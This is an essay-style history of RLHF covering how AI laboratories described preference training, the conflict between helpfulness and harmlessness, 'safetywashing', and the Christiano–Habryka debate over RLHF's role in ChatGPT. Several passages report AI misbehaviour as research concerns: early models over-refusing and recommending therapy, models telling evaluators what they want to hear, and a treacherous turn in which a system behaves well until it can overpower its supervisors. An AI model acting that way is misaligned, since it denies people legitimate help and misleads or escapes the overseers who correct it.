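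After that, companies had to train on preferences to compete. Developers could depart from RLHF in the strict sense, using DPO instead of PPO or an AI judge instead of human labelers, and still produce an assistant that people wanted to use. No major laboratory went back to offering the public a chatbot without preference training.

This makes "main commercial differentiator" a poor description of RLHF for most of ChatGPT's history. A company would have struggled without RLHF, but using it did not guarantee success. Google's Bard, for example, trailed far behind ChatGPT in users despite Google's much larger existing audience.

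## How companies described the method once they sold products built with it

From 2021, the laboratories that trained models on human comparisons also had to explain the method to customers, reporters and possible recruits. They cited six benefits: following the user's request, better answers, truthfulness, less harmful output, control of tone, and the safety of much stronger future systems. Like the researchers' earlier papers, these accounts are weak evidence of motive, but they show how the companies wanted people to see the method. Anthropic and DeepMind gave their accounts before either had offered the public a chatbot.

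### Anthropic's three words

In 2021, when Anthropic was less than a year old, Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They chose these words for being easy to remember and seeming to cover most of what people want from such a system. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

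Apart from the refusals, this could be the specification for a commercial assistant, but Askell and colleagues gave a safety reason for it. They feared "truly devastating results" if future systems became more powerful and still behaved unpredictably, and they thought the best preparation was to align the models they already had. If they and others kept failing, that would be a reason to spend more on alignment and to be more cautious about building and releasing larger models.

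An appendix defines alignment more generally, as the degree to which two agents rank possible outcomes in the same order. Suppose a user prefers a frank answer to a flattering one, and either of them to a refusal. An assistant that ranks flattery first, frankness second and refusal last agrees with the user on two of the three pairs. Askell and colleagues did not commit to this or any other measure of agreement. They also left open whose ranking should count, and pointed out that one assistant cannot fully match two people who want different things. By this definition, an assistant that refuses to help a customer build a bomb is poorly aligned with that customer.

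Askell and colleagues considered adding a fourth word, "handleable", for a system that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. Other researchers call a similar property corrigibility, and it is closely related to the older worry about systems that resist correction. Askell and colleagues called the word a good candidate but kept to three. As a result, the best-known definition of an aligned assistant leaves out the quality most closely tied to long-term safety. They added that developers might need other safeguards for systems that were not fully aligned.

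Their first assistant was a language model given a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations, without using human comparisons. The prompt made the model behave like an assistant, and the model often avoided harmful behaviour that the conversations had not covered. The researchers expected prompting to have limits, because a model might imitate an honest expert without being accurate about itself, so they compared reward models with imitation learning. The technical case for human comparisons rested largely on tasks with many grades of quality, such as writing summaries, where reward models did much better. Reward models had little advantage on pass-or-fail tasks, such as checking whether code works.

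### InstructGPT as an alignment result

OpenAI already had paying customers when it announced InstructGPT in January 2022. It wrote that its older models "aren't aligned with their users", and put following instructions first among the improvements, ahead of truthfulness and lower toxicity. It also repeated two arguments from the earlier research papers, about the limits of automatic measures and the danger of making a model worse at useful tasks. OpenAI said it would continue to review customers' applications, filter unsafe text and monitor for misuse, so it did not present training as a complete answer to safety.

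In interviews that day, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, connected the product to more distant aims. He told Axios that as AI systems took on more responsibility, it would be increasingly important for them to follow "the intentions of operators", stated and unstated. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, quoted him calling alignment critical to OpenAI's mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. Kahn also wrote that OpenAI already had an alignment problem with its only commercial product.

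Ouyang and colleagues were more exact about what they had measured. They tested truthfulness instead of honesty, because nobody could compare a model's statements with its beliefs. At first they asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but labelers had to guess too much about how people would use it. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or was "inappropriate" for a customer assistant. That last question measures both safety and product quality.

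The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, "since this is what we really care about". This seems inconsistent with putting helpfulness first in training, because a model learns what its trainers reward. They explained that training a model to be harmless even when a user wanted otherwise required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

### The conflict between helpful and harmless

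Anthropic's researchers addressed some of those decisions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published less than three months later. They gathered two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any writing or question and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as a plan for a bank robbery, which is called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

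Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these models had learned something that was wrong for the other task. A model trained only on helpfulness would tend to give its highest score to the clearest plan for the robbery, which is the reply labeled worse in a harmlessness comparison.

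Training on both sets largely solved the problem for large reward models. In another test, the researchers increased the weight of the harmlessness data:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

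The finished assistants still showed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred an assistant trained only for helpfulness to one trained for both, although the helpful-only assistant was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Early in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Replies such as "I can't answer that" are easy to learn and earn a high harmlessness score.

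The researchers blamed their own data, in which crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply. As a result, the model learned what to avoid but rarely saw a good response to a dangerous request. They hoped later models would act more like a hostage negotiator, who keeps talking and explains what is wrong with the request. In the meantime, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

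Harmlessness training made Anthropic's assistant lose some of the quality that crowdworkers rewarded. A company that wanted only to win helpfulness comparisons would have left it out, so including it is evidence that Anthropic had other priorities.

Bai and colleagues also argued that safety training need not reduce a model's general ability. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than the corresponding base models on standard tests when given no worked examples, and equally well when given some. They called this an "alignment bonus", in contrast to the loss of ability seen in InstructGPT. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse, possibly because nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The gains were modest even for large models. RLHF improved their largest code model on a programming test, but putting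 a few code examples in the base code model's prompt worked slightly better. For a company choosing a method, the more important finding was probably that large models did not get worse.

### OpenAI's accounts before and at the launch of ChatGPT

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning the language models it had deployed. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote it, distinguished a user's explicit intent, which is the instruction, from implicit intent, "such as truthfulness, fairness, and safety". This definition fits a customer who dislikes invented facts, but not one who asks for help with a theft, because it treats safety as part of what the user wants.

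Leike, Schulman and Wu openly listed commercial benefits. They repeated that customers preferred InstructGPT, and added that the API was a good place to test alignment methods because it offered a varied set of tasks that people would pay for. They put the human feedback behind InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours. That is about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, for each of the roughly 40 contractors. They also reported that some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the base models, a drawback they had missed on public benchmarks.

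The same post gives the clearest long-term argument in OpenAI's accounts from these years. The researchers did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, because people would be unable to judge work much harder than their own. Models "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear" instead of the truth. The researchers regarded RLHF as a building block for methods in which AI systems help people judge such work, and reported that a model trained to criticize its own summaries had helped people find 50% more flaws. They therefore still held the long-term aims of the 2018 agenda after the method was used in a product.

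The ChatGPT announcement three months later made much narrower claims. OpenAI credited RLHF with fewer harmful and untruthful outputs, but did not directly claim that it had made the answers more helpful. It attributed the chatbot's ability to answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes to the dialogue format. It explained the model without using the word "alignment" or mentioning AGI. It also acknowledged the conflict that Anthropic had studied, listing as a fault that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

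### Written rules and separate rewards

DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all looked for ways to avoid relying on a single judgment of "better" for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* presented DeepMind's Sparrow as helpful, correct and harmless. DeepMind's researchers divided harmlessness into 23 written rules, such as not threatening the user, and asked people about one rule at a time, so the developers decided what counted as harm and labelers judged only whether a reply broke the rule.

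Sparrow also addressed truthfulness, which is hard to improve through comparisons alone because labelers may not know the answer. The model could write a search query, which the software sent to Google, and then write its reply with the results in its prompt. The interface could show labelers the same results as evidence. DeepMind reported that this evidence supported Sparrow's answers to factual questions 78% of the time. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

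Anthropic then reduced the role of human judgment in training for harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human comparisons only to train for helpfulness. For harmlessness, an AI model compared replies against a list of written principles. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

OpenAI moved partly in the same direction. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, RLHF was its primary method for shaping the model's behavior at launch and made it "significantly safer". But GPT-4 was still brittle, and sometimes misbehaved on prompts where the instructions to labelers had been too vague. For an additional safety reward, GPT-4 instead classified answers using a written rubric. The policy was rewarded for answering requests known to be safe as well as for refusing harmful ones, which discourages the excessive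 caution that had made Anthropic's early policies less useful.

Meta kept human comparisons for both qualities but trained two reward models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one optimized for helpfulness and another for safety, each with some of the other's data. About 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, which made it more accurate when both replies were safe. The researchers then combined the two scores. If s is the safety score of an answer and h its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

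R = s, if the prompt was marked as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if s < 0.15
R = h, otherwise

If an answer to an ordinary request has h = 0.9 and s = 0.6, it receives 0.9. If the answer contains something dangerous and s drops to 0.1, it receives 0.1, however helpful it is. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers with s below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The rule explicitly puts safety ahead of helpfulness in the cases that the safety model recognizes, and scores all other answers on helpfulness.

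In May 2024, OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and said it intended researchers and labelers working on RLHF to use it as a guide. The draft's three broad objectives were to help developers and users reach their goals, to benefit humanity, and to reflect well on OpenAI. It also ranked a developer's instructions above a user's, so a business that builds a service on OpenAI's models can limit what its customers may ask for.

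OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, continued both themes in 2025. According to the GPT-4.5 card, new alignment techniques gave the model a better grasp of nuance and made its conversation more natural. The GPT-5 card described a change from training the model to refuse outright to training it to give "safe completions", answers that are as helpful as the safety rules allow. If a question has both innocent and dangerous uses, such a model might explain the general principle and leave out the hazardous details. Bai and colleagues had hoped for something similar in 2022.

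### Benefits cited in each document

The table lists the benefits that each document attributes to training on feedback, or gives as the purpose of that training.

| Document | Safety benefit | Product benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | Honest and harmless behaviour; preparation for stronger systems | Help with any text-based task |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT announcement, January 2022 | Fewer invented facts, slightly less toxic text | Better at following instructions |
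| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Harder to provoke into harmful replies | Helpful replies, with no loss of ability in large models |
| OpenAI, alignment approach, August 2022 | Truthfulness and fairness; a building block for aligning AGI | Customers' preference, at low training cost |
| *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, September 2022 | Fewer broken rules under provocation | More helpful answers, with evidence |
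| OpenAI, ChatGPT announcement, November 2022 | Fewer harmful and untruthful outputs | Part of making systems more useful |
| *Constitutional AI*, December 2022 | Much less harmful when trained for both qualities | Much better at following instructions |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, March 2023 | Refusal of harmful requests | Fewer refusals of safe requests |
| *Llama 2*, July 2023 | A reward model for safety | A reward model for helpfulness |
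| OpenAI, Model Spec, May 2024 | Benefit to humanity | Help for developers and users |

Safety and helpfulness both appear in every row of the table, so it does not support a simple story in which companies talked first about safety and later about helpfulness. The benefits that the ChatGPT announcement credits to RLHF are among the most focused on safety, though a sales pitch would be least surprising there. Truthfulness is hard to place in either column, because an invented fact can both mislead the public and annoy a paying customer.

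Long-term safety is prominent in the research papers of 2021 and 2022 and in OpenAI's post of August 2022, but absent from the reasons for using RLHF in the ChatGPT announcement. Part of the reason is that a product announcement mainly has to tell users what the product does and where it fails, whereas a research agenda has room to discuss AGI. OpenAI also presented control of tone as a benefit only later. In 2022 it reported tone mostly as a problem, when customers missed the creativity of the base models or ChatGPT was too wordy, but by 2025 it was presenting natural conversation as an achievement.

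### Whose intentions

The definition of "alignment" hardly changed once companies sold products built with the method, but people applied it to a different situation. Leike and colleagues had already defined it in 2018 as behaving in accordance with the user's intentions, and Ouyang and colleagues cited that definition when they wrote about InstructGPT. The typical worry in 2018 was that a capable system would pursue its own reading of a goal, whereas by 2022 the typical case was a model that received a request for a poem and replied with more requests for poems.

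It also became less clear who the user was. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the judgments of labelers, who had to guess what a customer had meant by a prompt. The labelers followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and the customers had mostly come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. The researchers admitted that they had aligned the model to these people and not to human values in general. They also warned that a customer's interests may differ from those of the people using its product. For example, a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

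Sutskever's "operators" and the Model Spec's ranking of developers above users settle some of these conflicts in favor of whoever runs the service. This is normal for business software. In this sense, a model that reliably obeys a business's instructions is aligned with that business, whether or not it serves the people it talks to. That is far from the meaning of alignment that concerned Bostrom and Russell, who were alarmed about whether anyone could stay in control of a very capable machine.

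### Safety as a selling point

Because the same word covers both satisfying customers and preventing disaster, a company can report progress on the easier problem and get credit for the harder one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this kind of practice "safetywashing". They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general ability, so a company can present a model that is only more capable as a safer one.

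The reception of InstructGPT shows how readers can be misled without any false statement. OpenAI's announcement claimed only "small decreases in toxic output generation". But Kahn introduced the subject with AGI, which he called "super-intelligent software", and ended by praising companies like OpenAI for making progress on the alignment problem. His readers could easily have concluded that a better product had reduced the danger from far more capable machines. OpenAI researchers wrote later that year that aligning the API was much easier than aligning AGI.

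Researchers inside the laboratories had noticed that the language of alignment could be misused. Askell and colleagues wrote that it was easy to imagine the terms "helpful, honest, and harmless" being distorted, "perhaps in intentionally Orwellian ways", and that companies might use progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness. They also acknowledged that their findings could help developers improve capabilities without any regard for safety. Ouyang and colleagues conceded in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data when they deploy them. They said their own work differed in its purpose, which was to make progress on aligning general-purpose models and not only to make one model do well at one company's task. Outsiders can't verify that purpose, and the training steps would look much the same either way.

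The safety language was probably not only marketing. OpenAI said that its method would not be enough for AGI and that its models were brittle, and Anthropic published experiments in which harmlessness training made its assistant less helpful. Advertising would normally leave out such admissions. They can also help a company recruit, and several of these posts invited researchers to apply for jobs. But a company that recruits safety researchers needs safety work for them to do, so this motive would still have led to real research.

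The commercial reply is that safety language described something customers were paying for. Kahn argued that InstructGPT was safer and more trustworthy, which is what matters to most businesses once a model performs well enough. VentureBeat reported that in a test, a chatbot built on GPT-3 had encouraged a hypothetical suicidal patient to kill themselves. No clinic could use such a system, however fluently it wrote. Sutskever went further and told the same reporter that alignment work would keep increasing the "capability, intelligence, and scope" of OpenAI's models, which treats progress in safety and progress in performance as the same thing.

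This reply is convincing for invented facts, insults and ignored instructions, where the customer and the public want the same thing. It is less well supported as an explanation of why customers chose InstructGPT, whose safety gains were small. OpenAI also wrote in its August post that it hoped InstructGPT would raise users' expectations about the safety of deployed models. Higher expectations would have helped the public, and also OpenAI, which already sold such a model.

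Refusals are a better test of whether companies wanted only to please users, because a refusal goes against the wishes of the person asking. All the major laboratories trained their assistants to refuse some requests, although Anthropic had measured that this made its models less helpful. But a company also has to consider regulators, business customers and newspapers, and the Model Spec's aim of reflecting well on OpenAI covers those audiences. Refusals therefore show that laboratories wanted more than high preference ratings, but not whether conscience or reputation mattered more to them.

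How companies treated data is more revealing, because sharing it can help competitors. Bai and colleagues warned that if alignment became tied up with "commercial moats", the whole industry could become less safe. They wanted companies to keep alignment data separate from commercial data and to publish the alignment data, and suggested that an independent organization with legal and ethical expertise might collect it. They released their own helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Meta later used Anthropic's harmlessness data, alongside its own, to train the safety reward model for Llama 2, so Anthropic's release helped a competitor make a safer product.

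## What the researchers said in hindsight

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published an account of why he had worked on RLHF. Some people concerned with AI safety were arguing that the method had mainly helped companies sell language models. Christiano was answering this accusation and already knew how the method had turned out, but he gave enough dates and names for his account to be checked against the papers of the time.

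### From a 2015 post to a product team

Christiano dated his first post on the idea to 2015. He already believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take actions they would rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could overpower its supervisors, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He wanted to work on remedies such as amplification. But most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more boring reasons, so the deeper problems did not interest them. He built the simple version to enable and motivate work on the remedies.

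When Paul Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using only synthetic feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling, and the published experiments used both. That summer Alec Radford, who went on to develop the first GPT model, helped him try the method on a language model built on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

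Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later thought both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic, which fits the publication dates. Counting from mid-2017, the language version would have taken 2.5 years instead of one and finished in late 2019, the year Ziegler and colleagues published their language work. The amplification prototype would have taken almost four years instead of 18 months and finished in early 2021, the year of the work on summarizing books.

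Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. He built the larger team behind the 2019 work. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. The team then wrote the 2020 paper on summaries, which Christiano described as polishing the result until it seemed "production-ready". Some members began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over the original team.

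The 2020 paper contains no product plan, but Christiano's account shows that one soon followed. OpenAI released the InstructGPT beta in January 2021, so the product work must have begun within months of the paper, if not before. "Production-ready" is a more favorable description than the paper's own, which includes warnings about cost and possible harms. The first beta model had only supervised fine-tuning, so OpenAI did not sell the polished method right away.

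Christiano's long-term motive is easier to confirm. The 2019 paper named amplification and debate as later steps. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that an aligned AI is trying to do what people want it to do. He guessed that the risk of failing at this made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, so he did not adopt the worry later to excuse ChatGPT's commercial success. The 2017 paper never mentions using AI to help with judging, which fits his recollection that his colleagues first had to be convinced the simple version could work at all.

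### Why he built the simple version first

Christiano's main argument was that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone has built the basic solution. A researcher who warned in 2016 that RLHF would fail in some exotic way would have persuaded few people, since nobody had built it and ordinary misbehaviour was common. With a working system, people can find out which predicted failures are real. Debate and recursive reward modeling also use the same parts as RLHF, above all a reward learned from an expensive judge.

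He added that building things teaches researchers which plans are practical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought engineers could build complicated systems in small steps.

He then answered several objections. One was that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks fine. He replied that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately give a model weak supervisors and have stronger ones check the results. Another objection was that RLHF is less safe than imitating people. He thought this was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain. Others thought the approach could never work for very capable systems. He accepted that this would be a powerful argument if true, but considered it an open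 question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures.

The objection most relevant to ChatGPT was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought this effect was small. He also disliked the strategy of holding the method back, which he compared to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would stay painful and voters would resist new ones. He argued that holding back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would later come more abruptly.

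In the discussion that followed, he said the most compelling argument against his work was that his team could have waited for others to build RLHF. The follow-up methods were his reason for starting early, but most of them did not work well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

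### The dispute with Oliver Habryka

Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of that to RLHF.

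Christiano gave other causes. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users, whereas earlier models served developers, and had made it much easier to try. The public had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, "or even how good GPT-3 was", so the chatbot came as a surprise. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good dialogues. He also thought someone would have closed the gap between what people believed and what the models could do, probably OpenAI when it released GPT-4.

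Habryka's opening claim was too strong, because ChatGPT also had a newer base model and conversational training data, but the rest of his argument did not depend on it. He argued that good example dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the chatbot from saying anything controversial. He considered controversial statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that those chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were much weaker. He thought examples gave developers finer control than comparisons, though he conceded that supervised fine-tuning gave worse results.

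When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting people that February, Habryka treated it as a test of RLHF. If Gwern was right that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, he wrote, the method had made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly. Microsoft quickly responded by shortening conversations, which did not settle the bet.

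Part of the disagreement may come from the two men having different answers in mind. Christiano based his view on side-by-side comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which suggested real but modest gains. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to open a chatbot to the public would worry mostly about the bad ones, so both men could be right.

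For a direct test, OpenAI would have had to train two chatbots from the same GPT-3.5 model, one with RLHF and the other with supervised fine-tuning on human work of equal cost, and offer both on the same free page. If Christiano was right, similar numbers of people would have come back to each. If Habryka was right, the supervised version would have lost users or embarrassed the company into withdrawing it. Only OpenAI could have run this test in 2022, and it released only one version.

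Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have used RLHF anyway. Christiano thought so. He believed that the group under John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had argued that the method would remove a commercial obstacle. He wanted an example of RLHF from a laboratory with no links to Christiano. Meta comes closest, but its RLHF model came after OpenAI had published the method and ChatGPT had shown there was demand, so it does not show what Meta would have done otherwise.

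On the $10 billion, they turned out to be closer than they had thought. Christiano first objected that if every cause had effects that large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual changes in investment. Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He also corrected his own objection, because independent causes do not simply add up. Their combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares:

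√(100 × 10²) = 100

If a hundred separate causes each moved investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total swing would therefore be $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. Even if ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion, many other causes could also have affected investment.

Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the resulting investment would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. These are guesses by two well-informed people, not measurements.

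In a footnote added long after the discussion, Christiano wrote that he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He still thought people overestimated how much RLHF changed a system's behaviour compared with the training developers would otherwise have used.

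Both men had a stake in the answer. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would remove a barrier to commercial use, so ChatGPT seemed to prove him right. He recalled Christiano telling him that such a large effect was unlikely, because capabilities researchers would otherwise already have been working on RLHF, but he admitted he might be misremembering. Christiano recalled saying only that RLHF would certainly come sooner or later. Neither quoted the earlier conversations. Christiano had reason to play down the commercial effect of work he was defending, though doing so also reduced his credit for the most successful AI product of the time.

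### What the people who built ChatGPT remembered

A few weeks later, Heaven (2023) interviewed four OpenAI employees for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. Much of what they said supports Christiano. Schulman said that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said that adding conversational data had made a big difference. Leike said that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

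Heaven called RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but none of the four used that phrase in the published interview. Leike said the model was more aligned with what people wanted to do with it. In the same answer he mentioned the dialogue, the easily accessible chat page and the model's attempts to be helpful, which mixes the effects of training with those of the interface. He led the alignment team and had reason to see alignment in the product's success. But he had also pointed out that the model was not fundamentally more capable, so he was not simply boasting.

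Leike's best evidence that human comparisons influenced ChatGPT was that it often began its refusals with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". He said nobody had explicitly put the phrase in. It was one of the things the raters ranked highly.

Some of the researchers' memories conflict with the documents or with each other. Fedus said that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models in their paper from GPT-3, and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model. Fedus may have meant the later models on the API, which also belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences, but Leike listed writing a refusal message among the things the team specifically wanted. Leike's version fits better with the behavior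 of InstructGPT, which also learned from human preferences but did not refuse dangerous requests.

In May 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that with GPT-3.5 available, a developer could have made something "decently close", though not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even good human answers are hard for a model to fit, because they may be unlike anything it would write. Without reinforcement learning, developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the edits. Schulman said this would have come "pretty close" but been "non-trivial".

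Schulman's account is the closest thing to an informed verdict on the dispute, and it supports Christiano on the main point. It carries extra weight because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had every reason to call it indispensable. But Christiano had imagined supervised training on good dialogues, while Schulman described a more laborious process in which people respond to each new version of the model. Schulman said this process "looks a bit more like RL". Human judgment of the model's own answers may therefore have mattered more than the algorithm that used it.

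Schulman also explained why the conversational form helped the training. Labelers for the earlier models had to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", and this poorly defined task confused both them and the model. People already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so the chatbot's personality became more coherent. Christiano had credited conversation with making ChatGPT easy to use. If Schulman is right, conversation also improved the human data, so it is hard to divide the credit between the chat format and the training. Schulman thought a chat page on top of text-davinci-003 would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, but that model was worse at knowing its limits and at getting facts right.

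By 2024, Schulman put more weight on post-training, meaning all the training that follows the original run on text. When Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. In January 2025, he and Barret Zoph, another former OpenAI researcher, gave a Stanford HAI seminar on the history of ChatGPT, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training*. Schulman's emphasis on post-training supports Habryka less than it first appears, because RLHF is only one part of post-training.

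In March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that ChatGPT's usability had mattered, not its underlying model. He credited "both the RLHF and the interface to it", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and said that a base model can pass tests but is not easy to use. This fits the InstructGPT results. But the underlying model mattered too, since neither a chat page nor human feedback would have made the original GPT-2 a popular assistant. Altman was also describing a product he was selling while rivals were releasing their own chatbots.

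### What OpenAI expected before the launch

Accounts from the first months after the launch show little sign that OpenAI expected a big commercial success. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in February 2023 that "None of us were that enamored by it". Forbes reported, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounted, that Altman and others had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They returned to it in November, when those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were drawing attention. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that an executive told staff that month to release "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks. This confused some employees, who had spent the year working towards GPT-4.

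Employees who knew about the launch placed bets on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). Five days after the launch, Brockman announced that it had reached a million users.

Later recollections mostly agree with these early reports. In TechYes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), team members described the project as a risky bet, since chatbots were then a neglected area of machine learning with no successful precedents. They had debated narrowing the product to meetings, writing or coding, until Schulman argued for keeping it broad. Some colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4. Accounts differ slightly on how the project stalled. Forbes described a decision to shelve it, while Schulman told Patel that people "forgot about chat for a little while" in their excitement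 over GPT-4. Both may be true, since a manager's decision can look like drifting attention to someone on the team.

OpenAI's decision to shelve its chatbot suggests that it didn't think it held a decisive commercial advantage, but its doubts were about the chatbot, not RLHF. Customers were already buying InstructGPT models, and Schulman recalled that instruction following was OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project that year because those models were going into production. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to invest in RLHF by 2022, but it did not foresee that a free chatbot would be the method's most successful use.

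### Safety as a reason to scale

In a video Anthropic published of its cofounders talking, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the smaller models were not smart enough for it. Another cofounder added, and Amodei agreed, that scaling at OpenAI was part of the work of the safety team Amodei had started, which wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take safety seriously.

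If Amodei's account is right, a safety project produced both the large models and the method for training them, and ChatGPT depended on safety research for both. That would also weaken Christiano's defence. He had said that safety researchers were more open to criticism for helping to train language models than for their work on RLHF, but the two would be hard to separate.

Statements from the time support a weaker version of this claim. Christiano's 2017 prototype had failed to impress, and Amodei told a reporter in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". So he saw human feedback as a reason for bigger models years before ChatGPT. It is harder to believe that it was "the whole reason". Anthropic's future founders had led the training of GPT-3, and the company's statement of its views on AI safety says that their 2019 finding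 that larger models trained on more data improved predictably partly justified the effort. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they needed something in addition to scale. The first belief gave him another reason to build a larger model.

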